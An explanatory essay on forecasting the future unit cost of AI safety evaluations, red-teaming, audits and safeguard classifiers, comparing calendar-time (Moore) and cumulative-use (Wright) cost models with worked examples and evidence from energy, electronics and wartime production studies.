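# Forecasting the cost of AI safety and evaluation tools: calendar time or cumulative use

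## What is being forecast, and what are the two ways to forecast it?

Developers of large AI models test them for dangerous behaviour before release and monitor them afterwards. A laboratory planning its budget, a regulator considering whether to make a test compulsory, or a foundation that funds outside audits will want to know what a given amount of this work will cost in, say, three years. Today's price is a poor guide, because the cost of most technologies changes considerably as they mature. Economists and engineers have two standard rules for forecasting that change. Under the first, cost depends on the date and falls by a constant percentage every year. Under the second, cost depends on the total amount made or used so far and falls by a constant percentage each time that total doubles. The first rule comes from microchips and the second from aircraft factories, so both need some adapting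 for AI safety, starting with identifying what there is to price.

### What the money buys

Safety tooling covers the tests, audits, monitors and safeguards that people use to find or reduce dangerous behaviour in AI systems, and the software that runs them. Question-and-answer benchmarks are usually the cheapest to run. The evaluator gives the model a fixed list of questions, on virology for instance, and a program marks the answers. Once experts have written the questions, nearly all the cost is computation, which grows with the number of questions and the length of the answers. Computation is also the main cost of agent evaluations, but each result takes far more of it. The model works on a task, such as breaking into a practice computer network, through many steps with real software tools, sometimes for hours. Evaluators repeat each task because outcomes vary from run to run, and engineers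 have to keep the practice environment working.

Human red-teaming, in which people try to talk or trick a model into harmful behaviour, requires labour. Expert baselines do too, because paid specialists attempt the same tasks as the model to provide a comparison for its score. Automated audits replace part of that labour. One model probes another in a large number of simulated conversations, software grades the transcripts, and people review the ones that look bad, so the cost is computation plus the review. Safeguards that run on every query cost money for as long as the product is in use. A classifier (a small model that screens requests and answers for, say, weapons instructions) adds a little computation to each exchange, so its total cost depends on how much the product is used, not on how many models the company releases.

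Unit cost means the cost of one defined piece of safety work of fixed quality, such as one full evaluation of one model or the screening of a million queries. Total spending is unit cost times quantity, so spending and unit cost can move in opposite directions. If the price of an evaluation halves and a laboratory runs it three times as often, its spending on that evaluation rises by 50 percent.

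How fast a cost falls depends on what is counted. Mishina, in *Learning by New Experiences*, reconstructed the wartime production of the B-17 bomber at Boeing's Seattle plant. The airframes delivered in September 1941 took an average of 142,837 hours of direct labour each; by August 1944 the figure was 15,316, a fall of 89 percent. The price the government paid fell only 40 percent between the first plane of the main production version and the last, from $242,200 to $144,824. Materials, not labour, dominate the total cost of an airplane. Mishina prefers to count hours because accountants spread overheads over products rather arbitrarily. The cost of an AI evaluation can likewise be measured by its computation, its staff hours or an outside evaluator's invoice, and these may fall at quite different speeds.

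Quality has to stay fixed because otherwise better work looks like work that hasn't become cheaper. The B-17 price, for example, doesn't account for the extra armament on later planes. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) mentions a more extreme case from Indian industry, where another team found that unit costs in research-intensive sectors tended to rise with experience. Those costs were not adjusted for quality, which suggests that the research went into better products rather than cheaper ones.

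This problem is acute for AI because the models being tested keep changing. A fixed-capability evaluation tests whether a model reaches a fixed level of performance, so its unit cost in 2029 can be compared directly with its unit cost in 2026. A frontier evaluation tests what the newest models can do at their best. Its content grows as the models improve, because the tasks and runs get longer and a specialist may need days instead of hours for the baseline. The price of a frontier evaluation could therefore rise for years even if each piece of work in it got cheaper. Both prices are worth forecasting, but the formulas below apply directly only to a fixed-capability evaluation, or to a frontier evaluation whose content the forecaster has first held constant.

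### The formulas

The time-based model, which is the general form of Moore's law, is

c(t) = c₀ exp(−mt)

where c₀ is unit cost today, t is the number of years from now and m sets the speed of the decline. Each year takes off the same share, 1 − exp(−m), so m = 0.3 means a fall of about 26 percent a year. The number of evaluations that anyone runs does not enter.

The cumulative-use model, or Wright's law, replaces the date with experience, meaning the total number of units produced or used so far:

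c(Q) = c₀ (Q/Q₀)^(−b)

Here Q₀ is experience today, Q is experience at the future date, and b is the learning exponent. People usually quote the learning rate instead, which is the percentage fall in unit cost per doubling of experience and equals 1 − 2^(−b). With b = 0.5, each doubling leaves 71 percent of the previous cost, so the learning rate is 29 percent. For the B-17, Mishina's simplest fit gives b = 0.472 and a fall of 27.9 percent in labour hours per doubling. The sign convention for b varies between papers. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (Ouassou, Straus and colleagues, 2021), for instance, includes the minus sign in b, so its b is negative when cost falls. Each doubling also requires twice as much additional experience as the last. A laboratory that has run 100 evaluations needs 100 more for its next doubling, then 200, then 400.

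The mixed model multiplies the two effects:

c = c₀ exp(−ht) (Q/Q₀)^(−b)

The rate h is autonomous progress, the part of the decline that would happen without any use of the tool. Lafond and colleagues use a formula of this form, which they take from the economist William Nordhaus. Setting b to zero gives the time-based model, and setting h to zero gives the cumulative-use model.

Suppose an evaluation costs $100,000 today and evaluators have run it 100 times. With invented but not outlandish parameters, the three formulas give these unit costs three years from now:

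| Model | 300 more runs by then | 50 more runs by then |
|---|---|---|
| Time-based, m = 0.3 | $40,700 | $40,700 |
| Cumulative-use, b = 0.5 | $50,000 | $81,600 |
| Mixed, h = 0.15, b = 0.25 | $45,100 | $57,600 |

Forecasting cost from cumulative use, rather than from the date alone, requires forecasting use first, and any error in that forecast carries through to the cost. Energy modellers face the same choice when they project the price of power plants. They call cost exogenous when it depends on time alone and endogenous when it depends on past investment. Ouassou and colleagues consider the endogenous version clearly more realistic, but concede that it makes the mathematics harder and overstates costs when some of the learning happens outside the system under study. That overstatement could be large for a safety tool, since most of the world's computing has nothing to do with safety.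 Past data may not show which model is right, because both can fit the same data when use grows at a steady pace.

Energy economists have also refined the basic formula in ways that suit safety tooling rather well. An automated audit is part computation and part human review, and there is no reason for both parts to get cheaper together. The simplest component formula in Ouassou and colleagues' review, with the sign of b changed to match the formulas above, splits cost into a share α that responds to experience and a remainder that does not:

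c(Q) = c₀ [(1 − α) + α (Q/Q₀)^(−b)]

If α = 0.6 and b = 0.5, quadrupling experience cuts unit cost to 70 percent of its starting level, a sixteenfold increase cuts it to 55 percent, and no amount of use cuts it below 40 percent. The part whose cost doesn't fall comes to make up most of the total. Something similar happens when every part gets cheaper with experience but at different rates. Ouassou and colleagues report a study of electrolysers, the devices that split water to make hydrogen, in which one component whose cost fell quickly made up 51 percent of the cost of a cell at the start and 24 percent after producers had made a thousand times as many cells. The learning rate of the whole device therefore declined as production grew, and a forecaster who extrapolated the early rate would have predicted costs that were too low.

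A forecast can also include research spending as a factor. A team may make audits cheaper by inventing a better method, and that saving comes from neither the passage of time nor the number of past audits. In their review, Ouassou and colleagues warn that a formula with experience as its only input will attribute such savings to use and so overestimate how much use lowers costs. Most studies still use only experience because data are lacking. The reviewers also caution that Wright's law holds only for technologies already on the market and that costs may even rise before that stage, which is relevant to young tools.

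### Where the rules came from

In 1936 Theodore Wright, director of engineering at the American aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, published a paper on what determines the cost of airplanes. He plotted cost against an airplane's number in the production sequence and found that the points formed a straight line on logarithmic scales, as a power law does. He had little evidence for this, since according to Mishina one of his series covered fewer than 150 airplanes and the other fewer than 40. Mishina also says that Wright chose a power law because it was convenient and fit well, and that he had no theory to support it. Mishina thinks it quite possible that Wright did not care whether the horizontal axis showed cumulative output or output per month.

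In *Arrow's "Learning by Doing" and Complexity Economics*, Geanakoplos states Wright's finding as a rule about the Nth airframe, whose labour hours are proportional to N^(−1/3). That is a learning rate of 21 percent, which later writers round to 20. *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses* attributes to Wright a rule about the average labour cost of all the airplanes built so far. If the average falls as N^(−b), the next unit costs about (1 − b) times the average for large N, or two-thirds of it when b is one-third. In that case, a forecaster who budgets for the next evaluation using the average cost of past ones will request about 50 percent more than the work needs.

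Wright attributed the decline to workers becoming more proficient and meeting fewer disruptive changes, set-up time being spread over more airplanes, and better tooling that let the factory employ less skilled people. Mishina points out that Adam Smith had explained the productivity of a pin factory in almost the same terms, and Smith was describing large-scale production, which depends on a factory's daily output rather than its cumulative output. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, finds that only one of Wright's explanations is unambiguously about an organisation learning, and notes that Wright took care not to call his result a learning curve. By 1968, however, the Boston Consulting Group was asserting that all costs, not just labour, fall by 20 to 30 percent each time cumulative output doubles, without limit.

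The calendar rule began with Gordon Moore, who ran research and development at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor. He drew a line through five points covering 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. Each point showed the number of components per chip at which the cost per component was lowest at the time. Packing more components onto a chip lowers the cost of each one until so many chips come out defective that the cost rises again. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) put the lowest-cost number at 50, said that it had roughly doubled every year, and projected that it would reach 65,000 by 1975. He also forecast that a component would cost a tenth as much to manufacture by 1970, which is m = 0.46 in the time-based formula, or a fall of 37 percent a year.

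Moore's forecast assumed that the industry would do the necessary production and engineering work, although it did not explicitly depend on how many chips the industry sold. He expected the cheapest circuits of 1970 to hold about 1,000 components only if manufacturers could make them in moderate quantities, and he wrote that raising the share of working chips would take engineering effort.

### What each model assumes about causes

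Growth economists of the 1950s, most notably Robert Solow, treated technical progress as something that happens as time passes, a view Geanakoplos likens to Moore's law. Arrow (1962), in *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing*, found this unsatisfactory. Arrow wrote that trend projections are "basically a confession of ignorance" and, worse in practice, "are not policy variables", since governments cannot control the passage of time. Arrow proposed instead that progress comes from the experience of production. The evidence included Wright's work on airframes and the Horndal iron works in Sweden, where output per hour rose by nearly 2 percent a year for 15 years with no new investment. Horndal's steady gain on unchanged equipment shows that new machines were not responsible, but it fits progress with time about as well as progress with cumulative output.

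A forecaster who uses the time-based model for safety tooling assumes that progress comes from outside the field. Chips and grading models get cheaper and general-purpose software improves, so an evaluation that nobody has run since last year costs less to run this year. This progress comes from people working in other industries for other reasons, much as solar panels, in Ouassou and colleagues' account, owe much of their improvement to semiconductor electronics. A calendar trend can also come from within the field. Mishina mentions an alternative reading of the learning curve in which people improve a process by thinking about it over time, regardless of how many units they produce.

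Under the cumulative-use model, use itself produces the progress. Clancy's *How useful are learning curves, really?* describes technological progress in such models as an incidental outcome of production. Evaluators who have put fifty models through an agent test have repaired broken tasks, written set-up scripts and learned which transcripts a person has to read. This makes the fifty-first model cheaper to test, which it would not be if the laboratory had skipped the first fifty. Arrow's own idea of experience was narrower than a count of repetitions. On Geanakoplos's reading, he concluded that people learn by solving new problems, not by repeating old ones. If so, running an unchanged benchmark on one more model might add to Q without teaching the evaluators anything.

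The practical difference is whether testing more now lowers later prices. If progress comes from outside, a laboratory that doubles its testing pays for twice as many tests and does not affect their future unit cost. If progress comes from use, part of the money also makes later tests cheaper. Solow eventually combined the two ideas in *Learning from 'Learning by Doing'*. In his theory, continuous improvement lowers the labour in each unit fairly smoothly as investment goes on, while separate innovations arrive at random and cut it in jumps. The mixed formula includes both sources of progress but spreads the jumps evenly over the years, so a forecast for a particular year can be well off even when h and b are right.

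## When do the two models give the same projection, and when do they differ?

If experience grows by the same percentage every year, the time-based and cumulative-use models give identical projections. They part only when the growth of use speeds up or slows down. To see why, write steady growth as

Q(t) = Q₀ exp(gt)

where g is the growth rate of experience, and put this into Wright's law:

c(t) = c₀ (Q(t)/Q₀)^(−b) = c₀ exp(−bgt)

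When experience grows exponentially at rate g, the experience-based model becomes the time-based model with m = bg. The algebra also works in reverse. If cost falls with the date as exp(−mt) and experience Q grows as exp(gt), then eliminating t leaves cost proportional to Q^(−m/g). A plot of cost against experience will then show a perfect learning curve with b = m/g, even if nobody learned anything from use. Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979, and the result is known as Sahal's identity.

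Steady growth is the normal case. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) examined cost and production records for 62 technologies, each covering 10 to 39 years, and found that cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in almost every one. Their direct estimates of b nearly matched the ratio m/g across the whole collection. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, repeated the check on 51 products with a different statistical method. For solar panels, cost fell at a continuous rate of 0.121 a year while experience grew at 0.318, so the identity predicts an exponent of 0.381, compared with their direct estimate of 0.380.

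Experience grows smoothly partly because it is a running total, so a single bad year hardly affects it. Lafond and colleagues show that if yearly output grows at an average rate g with random ups and downs, the variance of experience growth is about tanh(g/2) times the variance of output growth. This factor is one-third for output that doubles every year. For output that grows by 5 percent a year, it is about one-fortieth, so even large swings in demand barely change the growth of experience. Changes in demand show up faster in the running total for safety tools than for most products, because a young tool's total consists largely of recent use.

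### One evaluation with four possible futures

Suppose an evaluation costs $10,000 per run today, evaluators have run it 1,000 times, and that cumulative total has doubled every year. An analyst has fitted a learning exponent of b = 0.5 to the past costs. Doubling every year means g = ln 2, or 0.693, so m = 0.5 × 0.693 = 0.347 and unit cost has been falling by 29 percent a year. The formulas treat growth as continuous, so evaluators are currently running the evaluation at a rate of 693 times a year, at an annual cost of $6.93 million.

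Both models fit this history perfectly. The table shows their projections for three years from now under four assumptions about use. The annual bill is based on the yearly volume at that date.

| Use over the next three years | Total runs | Runs a year | Unit cost: time-based | Unit cost: cumulative-use | Annual bill: time-based | Annual bill: cumulative-use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience keeps doubling yearly | 8,000 | 5,545 | $3,536 | $3,536 | $19.6 million | $19.6 million |
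| Annual runs stay at today's 693 | 3,079 | 693 | $3,536 | $5,699 | $2.45 million | $3.95 million |
| Experience quadruples yearly | 64,000 | 88,723 | $3,536 | $1,250 | $314 million | $111 million |
| Testing stops | 1,000 | 0 | $3,536 | $10,000 | 0 | 0 |

The gap between the models depends on how far experience is from its old trend. The cumulative-use price divided by the time-based price equals (Q/Q_trend)^(−b), where Q is experience and Q_trend is the experience that steady growth would have produced. With flat use, experience reaches 38 percent of its trend value, so the cumulative-use price is 61 percent higher than the time-based price. In the surge, experience reaches eight times its trend value, and the cumulative-use price is 65 percent lower.

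Flat use is a severe slowdown for a quantity that has been doubling. At 693 runs a year, evaluators would need just over ten years to bring the total to 8,000, the point at which the cumulative-use model projects a cost of $3,536. The slowdown is also hard to detect in prices at first. One year after use levels off, the calendar-time model projects $7,071 and the cumulative-use model projects $7,685, a 9 percent difference that ordinary variation in invoices could easily hide. After two years the difference is 29 percent.

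The surge matters most to a regulator considering making the evaluation compulsory. Volume rises so much that the annual bill increases under both models, by a factor of 16 if use lowers cost and by a factor of 45 if only time does. The two annual bills differ by about $200 million, compared with $1.5 million when use is flat. Over three years, the surge costs $140 million under the cumulative-use model and $288 million under the time-based one. With flat use, the three-year totals are much closer, at $15.1 million under the cumulative-use model and $12.9 million under the time-based one, because the projections start from the same price and diverge gradually.

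Solar power is a real case of the same disagreement. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, extrapolate the time trend and project that solar electricity will cost about 8 dollars per megawatt-hour in 2050. Wright's law would give the same figure if solar capacity kept growing at its present rate. That growth can't last, because solar and wind would then supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036. With more plausible deployment, Wright's law gives 12 to 15 dollars, 50 to almost 90 percent more. Baumgärtner and Farmer consider this difference small compared with the uncertainty of the forecasts, and regard the choice between the two methods as an open question.

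Some safety tools will run into a similar limit. A full evaluation can be repeated for every new version of a model and every outside auditor, but only so many models are worth testing. A classifier can be used many more times because it runs on every query. Assuming steady growth in use could therefore remain reasonable for the classifier for years after it stopped being reasonable for the evaluation.

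### Why a fitted learning curve exaggerates the effect of use

The table took b = 0.5 at face value. Nordhaus (2014), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, argues that estimates of this kind will generally be too high. The argument starts from the mixed model. If autonomous progress lowers cost at rate h and learning lowers it at rate bg, cost falls each year at the combined rate

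p = h + bg

An analyst who leaves h out and explains cost by experience alone will assign the whole decline to use. The fitted exponent is then

p/g = b + h/g

which exceeds the true b whenever h is positive. More data will not help as long as growth is steady, because h and b enter the record only through their combined effect.

In the example, the observed rate of decline is 0.347. If cheaper computing and better general-purpose software account for h = 0.20 of it, learning accounts for the remaining 0.147, and dividing this by 0.693 gives a b of about 0.21. A doubling of experience then cuts cost by 14 percent, but an analyst who ignores autonomous progress would report 29 percent. Past costs would look the same with b = 0.5 and no autonomous progress, with b = 0.21 and h = 0.20, or with b = 0 and h = 0.347, but the projections differ. With b = 0.21 and h = 0.20, flat use gives a unit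 cost of $4,326 after three years and an annual bill of $3.0 million, while the surge gives $2,278 and $202 million. If testing stops, the unit cost still falls to $5,488.

The error is h/g, so it is largest for tools whose use grows slowly. Autonomous progress of 0.20 adds 0.29 to the fitted exponent when experience doubles every year, but 2 when experience grows at a rate of 0.10. Lafond and colleagues report an exponent of similar size, 1.68 for isopropyl alcohol, which would mean that each doubling of experience cuts cost by 69 percent. Experience with isopropyl alcohol grew by about 2 percent a year while its cost fell by about 4 percent. They attribute very high exponents to how they estimated production before their records began, which makes experience grow more slowly for products with low growth. An omitted time trend would also raise the exponent, and it is impossible to tell from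 the exponent alone how much each contributes.

Nordhaus uses h for everything that lowers cost other than the learning curve, including research, inventions, spillovers from other industries and economies of scale. This is broader than autonomous progress, because economies of scale depend on how many evaluations a team runs each year. These economies would stop growing in the flat-use case and disappear if testing stopped. A forecaster who estimates h from a period of rapid growth and applies it to a slowdown may therefore project prices that are too low, even after correcting b.

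The fitted exponent can also be too low. If specialists' wages rise, or evaluators add tasks to a test but still count each run as one unit, these changes push cost up independently of use, and h is negative. With a true b of 0.5 and h = −0.10 in the example, the fitted exponent would be 0.36. Learning curves fitted to frontier evaluations are therefore suspect, because an analyst may mistake a flat price for a lack of learning.

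Using both aggregate and industry data, Nordhaus also finds that the learning parameters estimated from simple models change with the specification. In models used to choose between technologies, an inflated exponent b makes the full cost of another unit look too low, because the calculation includes future savings that the unit won't deliver. This biases the plan towards the technology with the most inflated exponent and distorts the choice of when to spend.

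### When low prices cause use

A fall in cost can also cause use to rise. A laboratory that pays $10,000 for an evaluation might run it only on major releases, but if the price fell to $1,000, it might run the same evaluation on every internal version.

Nordhaus represents this with a second equation,

g = εp + z

Here ε is the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by one percent, and z is the growth in use from all other causes. A laboratory with a fixed testing budget has an elasticity of one, because it spends the same sum whatever the price. Solving the two equations together gives a fitted exponent of

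(h + bz) / (εh + z)

In the extreme case where use teaches evaluators nothing (b = 0) and demand grows only because the price falls (z = 0), the formula reduces to 1/ε. With an elasticity of 2 and h = 0.347, experience doubles every year, cost falls by 29 percent a year, and the analyst estimates b = 0.5. These numbers all match the original example, even though no learning occurs. The fitted exponent measures only how strongly buyers respond to price, so paying for extra evaluations would not make later ones cheaper.

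If h is zero, however, the formula reduces to b. Steady price-driven growth in use therefore does not bias the estimate unless there is also some autonomous progress for use to respond to. Reverse causation is a more serious problem when growth is uneven, but an analyst needs uneven growth to separate the effect of time from that of experience. If the price of computing drops sharply one year, evaluations get cheaper and laboratories run more of them, so use jumps as cost falls. Even a regression that includes both the date and experience will attribute some of that fall in cost to the jump in use. If every fluctuation in use were a response to price, the regression would return roughly 1/ε again.

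### What can separate the models

A break in the growth of use is the most obvious source of evidence, and how much an analyst can learn from it depends on its size. Suppose the analyst regresses the yearly change in log cost on the yearly growth of experience and lets the intercept stand for autonomous progress. The standard error of b is roughly

σ / (s√n)

where σ is the random yearly variation in cost, s is the standard deviation of experience growth and n is the number of years. If growth is perfectly steady, s is zero and the analyst cannot estimate b at all.

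Separating learning from outside progress is hard even for solar panels. In the roughly 40 years of data that Lafond and colleagues use, σ is 0.145 and s is 0.133. The standard error is about 0.17, which gives a 95 percent margin of about 0.34 either way, while the exponent they estimate with time left out is only 0.38. Four decades of data on one of the world's most closely studied technologies would therefore barely distinguish strong learning from almost none, and no AI evaluation has a record nearly as long. Nagy and colleagues found that the mixed model fitted past data well but produced large and inconsistent errors when predicting costs it had not been fitted to. They dropped it from their comparison and took this as a sign of how difficult it is to separate the two effects.

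A forecaster might give up on separating the two and simply assume that Wright's law is true. Uneven growth in the past still helps in that case, though less than one might hope. With the notation changed slightly, Lafond and colleagues show that the expected squared error of a forecast of log cost τ years ahead is

σ² [τ + (τ²/n) × r_f² / (r_p² + s²)]

where r_p is the average past growth rate of experience and r_f is the average future rate. The first term comes from future shocks and the second from uncertainty about the exponent. For a three-year forecast based on five yearly changes, steady growth gives 4.8σ², exactly the same as for the time-based model. If past growth had been so erratic that its standard deviation equalled its mean, this would fall to 3.9σ², and the typical error would be only 10 percent smaller. But if growth had been steady and then doubled its rate, as in the surge,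 the figure would rise to 10.2σ² and the typical error would be 46 percent larger. The cumulative-use forecast is therefore least precise in the very case where its answer differs most in dollars from the time-based one.

Breaks can also mislead when the product changes at the same time. McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010), in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, found that the cost of building American coal plants fell by a factor of 5.4 between 1902 and 1970 and then rose, at least partly because new plants had to control pollution. They argue that an extrapolation may hold only while a product faces fixed performance criteria, and mention higher safety as one of the demands that can break a trend. A new law requiring evaluations could easily change both the volume of testing and what counts as an adequate test, in which case an analyst comparing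 prices before and after the law would be comparing different products.

A complete halt in evaluations provides better evidence about autonomous progress than a slowdown does. If nobody has run an evaluation for three years and a new team can now run the identical test for much less, the saving did not come from experience with that test. Lafond and colleagues cite other researchers' work on technologies that improved significantly with little accumulated production experience. Evaluators could run this check deliberately by pricing a new run of a benchmark that has gone unused for years. I expect this to work fairly well for computation, which is easy to price, but less well for staff time. The new run may look too expensive if the old team has left and taken its knowledge with it, or too cheap if the new team has gained experience on other evaluations.

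Outside shocks to demand solve the problem of reverse causation because they change use for reasons unrelated to price. The Second World War was such a shock for American arms makers, and Lafond and colleagues used it to separate the effects of time and experience. They attributed roughly half of the fall in cost to each. For safety tooling, the nearest equivalents would be a legal deadline, a large grant for outside audits, or a public incident after which every laboratory orders the same test. In the mixed version of the example, a grant that doubled experience overnight would cut unit cost by 14 percent if b is 0.21 and by 29 percent if it is 0.5, too quickly for autonomous progress to contribute.

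Real shocks rarely separate the two models cleanly. A sudden rush of orders can raise prices for a while because scarce qualified evaluators can charge more, so an analyst should count staff hours and computation as well as invoices. A deadline may also attract research money. Ouassou and colleagues point out that a curve based on experience alone keeps its predictive power while research spending and production move together, but that the distinction between them matters once they diverge. If a law raises both at once, the analyst can measure the law's effect on cost but not how much of that effect came from use. Even a large shock to one tool provides only one observation.

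Comparing several tools over the same years can make up for the shortage of long records. If autonomous progress lowers all their costs at the same rate, the tools whose use grew faster should have become cheaper faster, and the size of the difference gives b. But the assumption of a common rate is weak. In Lafond and colleagues' data, experience grew by about 43 percent a year for wind turbines and about 5 percent for geothermal electricity, yet the cost of geothermal electricity fell slightly faster. The data cover different periods, but the technologies also differ, and a question-and-answer benchmark differs from a human red-teaming exercise at least as much. Reverse causation is also a problem, since the tools that benefit most from cheap computing will also attract the most new use.

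Comparing the same tool across laboratories removes some of these differences but adds another difficulty, because knowledge spreads between laboratories. Baumgärtner and Farmer studied what countries pay for the parts of a solar or wind project other than the panels or turbines, such as installation and permits. Where these costs were unusually high or low, they moved back towards the global average over about five to seven years, plausibly because countries learned from one another. If laboratories share methods in the same way, one that runs few evaluations will get cheaper tests from the experience of the others, and a comparison between laboratories will understate how much use lowers costs for the field as a whole. But more use does not always lower costs. In the same study, these other costs fell by about 12 percent a year for solar but have not fallen for wind in almost three decades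 of rapid building, perhaps because bigger turbines are harder to install.

A funder could improve on all of these comparisons by randomly choosing which evaluations get extra use. It could take twenty similar new evaluations, each run 100 times so far, and subsidise ten chosen by lot. If cumulative runs double each year for the unsubsidised evaluations and quadruple for the subsidised ones, the totals after two years will be 400 and 1,600 runs per evaluation. The subsidised evaluations should then cost half as much as the others if b is 0.5, 25 percent less if b is 0.21, and the same if use has no effect. With yearly noise as large as that of solar panels, the standard error of b would be about 0.07, well under half the standard error from 40 years of solar data. The extra 1,200 runs per evaluation are affordable only because the tools are young. If each evaluation had already been run 100,000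 times, the same experiment would take 1.2 million extra runs per evaluation. The funder would also have to keep the content of each test fixed and use separate teams, since lessons that spread from the subsidised evaluations to the others would make b look smaller than it is.

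## Which model has predicted costs better in other technologies?

The cumulative-use model has predicted costs slightly better than the time-based one in the largest comparisons, but the researchers gave it the true figures for future production, which no real forecaster has. They tested the models by hindcasting. An analyst fits each formula to an old technology's costs through, say, 1975, forecasts the later costs and measures the error, then repeats the process with a cut-off of 1976. Unlike a fit to the whole record, this test reveals when a formula with many adjustable parameters follows past costs closely but forecasts badly.

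The usual measure of error is the difference between the logarithms of the forecast and the actual cost. If an analyst forecasts $6,000 for something that costs $4,000, the error is 0.41. A forecast of $2,667 would be wrong by the same amount in the other direction. Using logarithms lets researchers pool errors from products with very different prices, such as beer and transistors.

### Six formulas and 62 technologies

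Nagy and colleagues hindcast the costs of their 62 technologies with six formulas. Three of these are the time-based, cumulative-use and mixed models. The other three use annual production, or cumulative production in a different form.

| Formula | Cost depends on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | Cumulative production | Best overall |
| Wright, lagged | Cumulative production one year earlier | Similar to Wright |
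| Moore | The date | Slightly worse at long horizons |
| Goddard | Annual production | Worse at short horizons |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Cumulative and annual production | Worst at long horizons |
| Nordhaus | The date and cumulative production | Dropped for large, erratic errors |

The gaps between the five remaining formulas were small. The difference between how fast Moore's and Wright's errors grew with the forecast horizon was borderline significant at the 5 percent level. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. Beer, sodium, refined cane sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast. Knowing whether a safety tool's cost behaves like that of beer or that of computer memory would therefore help a forecaster more than choosing the right formula.

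Goddard's formula predicted costs better than one might expect, given that it ignores all production before the current year. Nagy and colleagues infer that economies of scale matter, but say their data are a weak test of this because annual production rarely fell much in any of the technologies. They attribute the poor long-range forecasts of the Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen formula to its extra parameter, which makes overfitting easier.

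Every formula had large errors. Using solar data up to 2009, the same team forecast that electricity from household panels would cost 2 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. That range reflects the typical error, so the actual cost could easily fall outside it.

### How errors grow with the horizon

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, calculated how large such errors should be. They applied the time-based model to 53 technologies but treated cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that it falls by an average percentage each year, plus or minus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. Their forecasts therefore start from the latest price. A forecast from a fitted trend line starts from the line instead, so it can project a sudden drop next year just because this year's price was above the trend. Starting from the latest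 price gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

If K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, τ the number of years ahead and m the number of yearly changes in the record, the expected squared error of the log forecast is

K² (τ + τ²/m)

This equals the error formula given earlier for the cumulative-use model when use grows steadily. Over long horizons, the larger part of the error is the second term, which comes from estimating the trend on a short record.

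Suppose K is 0.15, about the value for solar panels, and an evaluation has a record of five yearly cost changes. The 95 percent range for a forecast three years ahead runs from roughly half the central figure to almost double it. For ten years ahead, it runs from a fifth of the central figure to five times it. With 40 yearly changes on record, that factor of five would shrink to 2.8. These ranges assume that the forecaster knows K, and they would be wider if K had to be estimated from five observations. Cost changes also tend to persist from one year to the next, which widens the range by about 20 percent over long horizons.

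Farmer and Lafond use three energy sources to show how much cost trends differ between technologies. The price of coal, adjusted for inflation, has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years without a long-term trend. Nuclear electricity became two or three times more expensive over the period they studied, and for several decades experts' forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by about a factor of three. The price of a watt of solar capacity fell from about $1,910 in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars.

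Costs do sometimes break from their trend, but in these data the breaks were not large or common enough to make extrapolation useless. Lafond and colleagues, who reused the sample, report that all 53 technologies in it had a significant rate of improvement. Because of this bias, the results measure how well an established decline can be extrapolated, not how likely the cost of a new tool is to fall in the first place.

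### Why Wright's law was only slightly better

Lafond and colleagues compared the two models on 51 of these technologies. They had to drop electric ranges, whose production did not grow, and DNA sequencing, for which they could find no production data. Forecasters of safety tool costs will often lack such data too. If nobody has counted how many times laboratories have run an evaluation, forecasters can fit only the time-based model.

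The team estimated each model from six years of data and forecast up to 20 years ahead, moving the six-year window through each record. The two models' errors were highly correlated and usually similar in size. Wright's law did slightly better overall, mainly at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to compare.

Experience in most of these industries grew at a nearly constant rate, so knowing future experience added little to knowing the date. The same holds for individual products. The table shows how much yearly variation in log cost each model left unexplained over the full record for four electronic products and for solar panels, so lower values are better.

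| Product | Yearly fall in cost | Yearly growth in experience | Unexplained: time-based | Unexplained: cumulative-use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 39% | 79% | 0.240 | 0.226 |
| Memory chips (DRAM) | 36% | 89% | 0.383 | 0.380 |
| Hard disks | 45% | 84% | 0.314 | 0.364 |
| Laser diodes | 25% | 128% | 0.202 | 0.227 |
| Solar panels | 11% | 37% | 0.153 | 0.145 |

Wright's law fits transistors and solar panels somewhat better, while a calendar-time model fits hard disks and laser diodes better. The two models fit memory chips almost equally well.

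Wright's small overall advantage could easily disappear in a real forecast, because both hindcasting studies used actual future production, which a forecaster would have to estimate. With solar's exponent of 0.38, a forecaster who overestimates future cumulative production by a factor of two will underestimate cost by 23 percent, even if the learning curve is exactly right. Lafond and colleagues therefore recommend the time-based model when business continues as usual, because it is simpler and almost as accurate, but prefer Wright's law when the planner can decide how much to produce.

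The data may also favour Wright's law because they come from published work on experience curves, where products whose costs were unrelated to cumulative production would have been less likely to appear. An earlier comparison, by Alberth in 2008, found that Wright's law performed far better, but it measured the forecast horizon in doublings of production rather than years.

### The wartime test

Hindcasts cannot establish whether use causes costs to fall, because both models can forecast well even when only one describes the cause. The best evidence on cause comes from American arms production in the Second World War, which Lafond and colleagues treated as a natural experiment. Orders depended mainly on the fighting rather than on price, which removes most of the problem of reverse causation. In March 1942 the War Production Board set three criteria for placing contracts. Speed of delivery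 came first, and price was no longer included.

Production also rose and fell abruptly, which helps to separate the effect of experience from the effect of time. Ford began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September and cut output sharply by the following spring. The labour hours needed for each car kept falling throughout. If cost had depended on the monthly rate of production, it should have risen again when output dropped.

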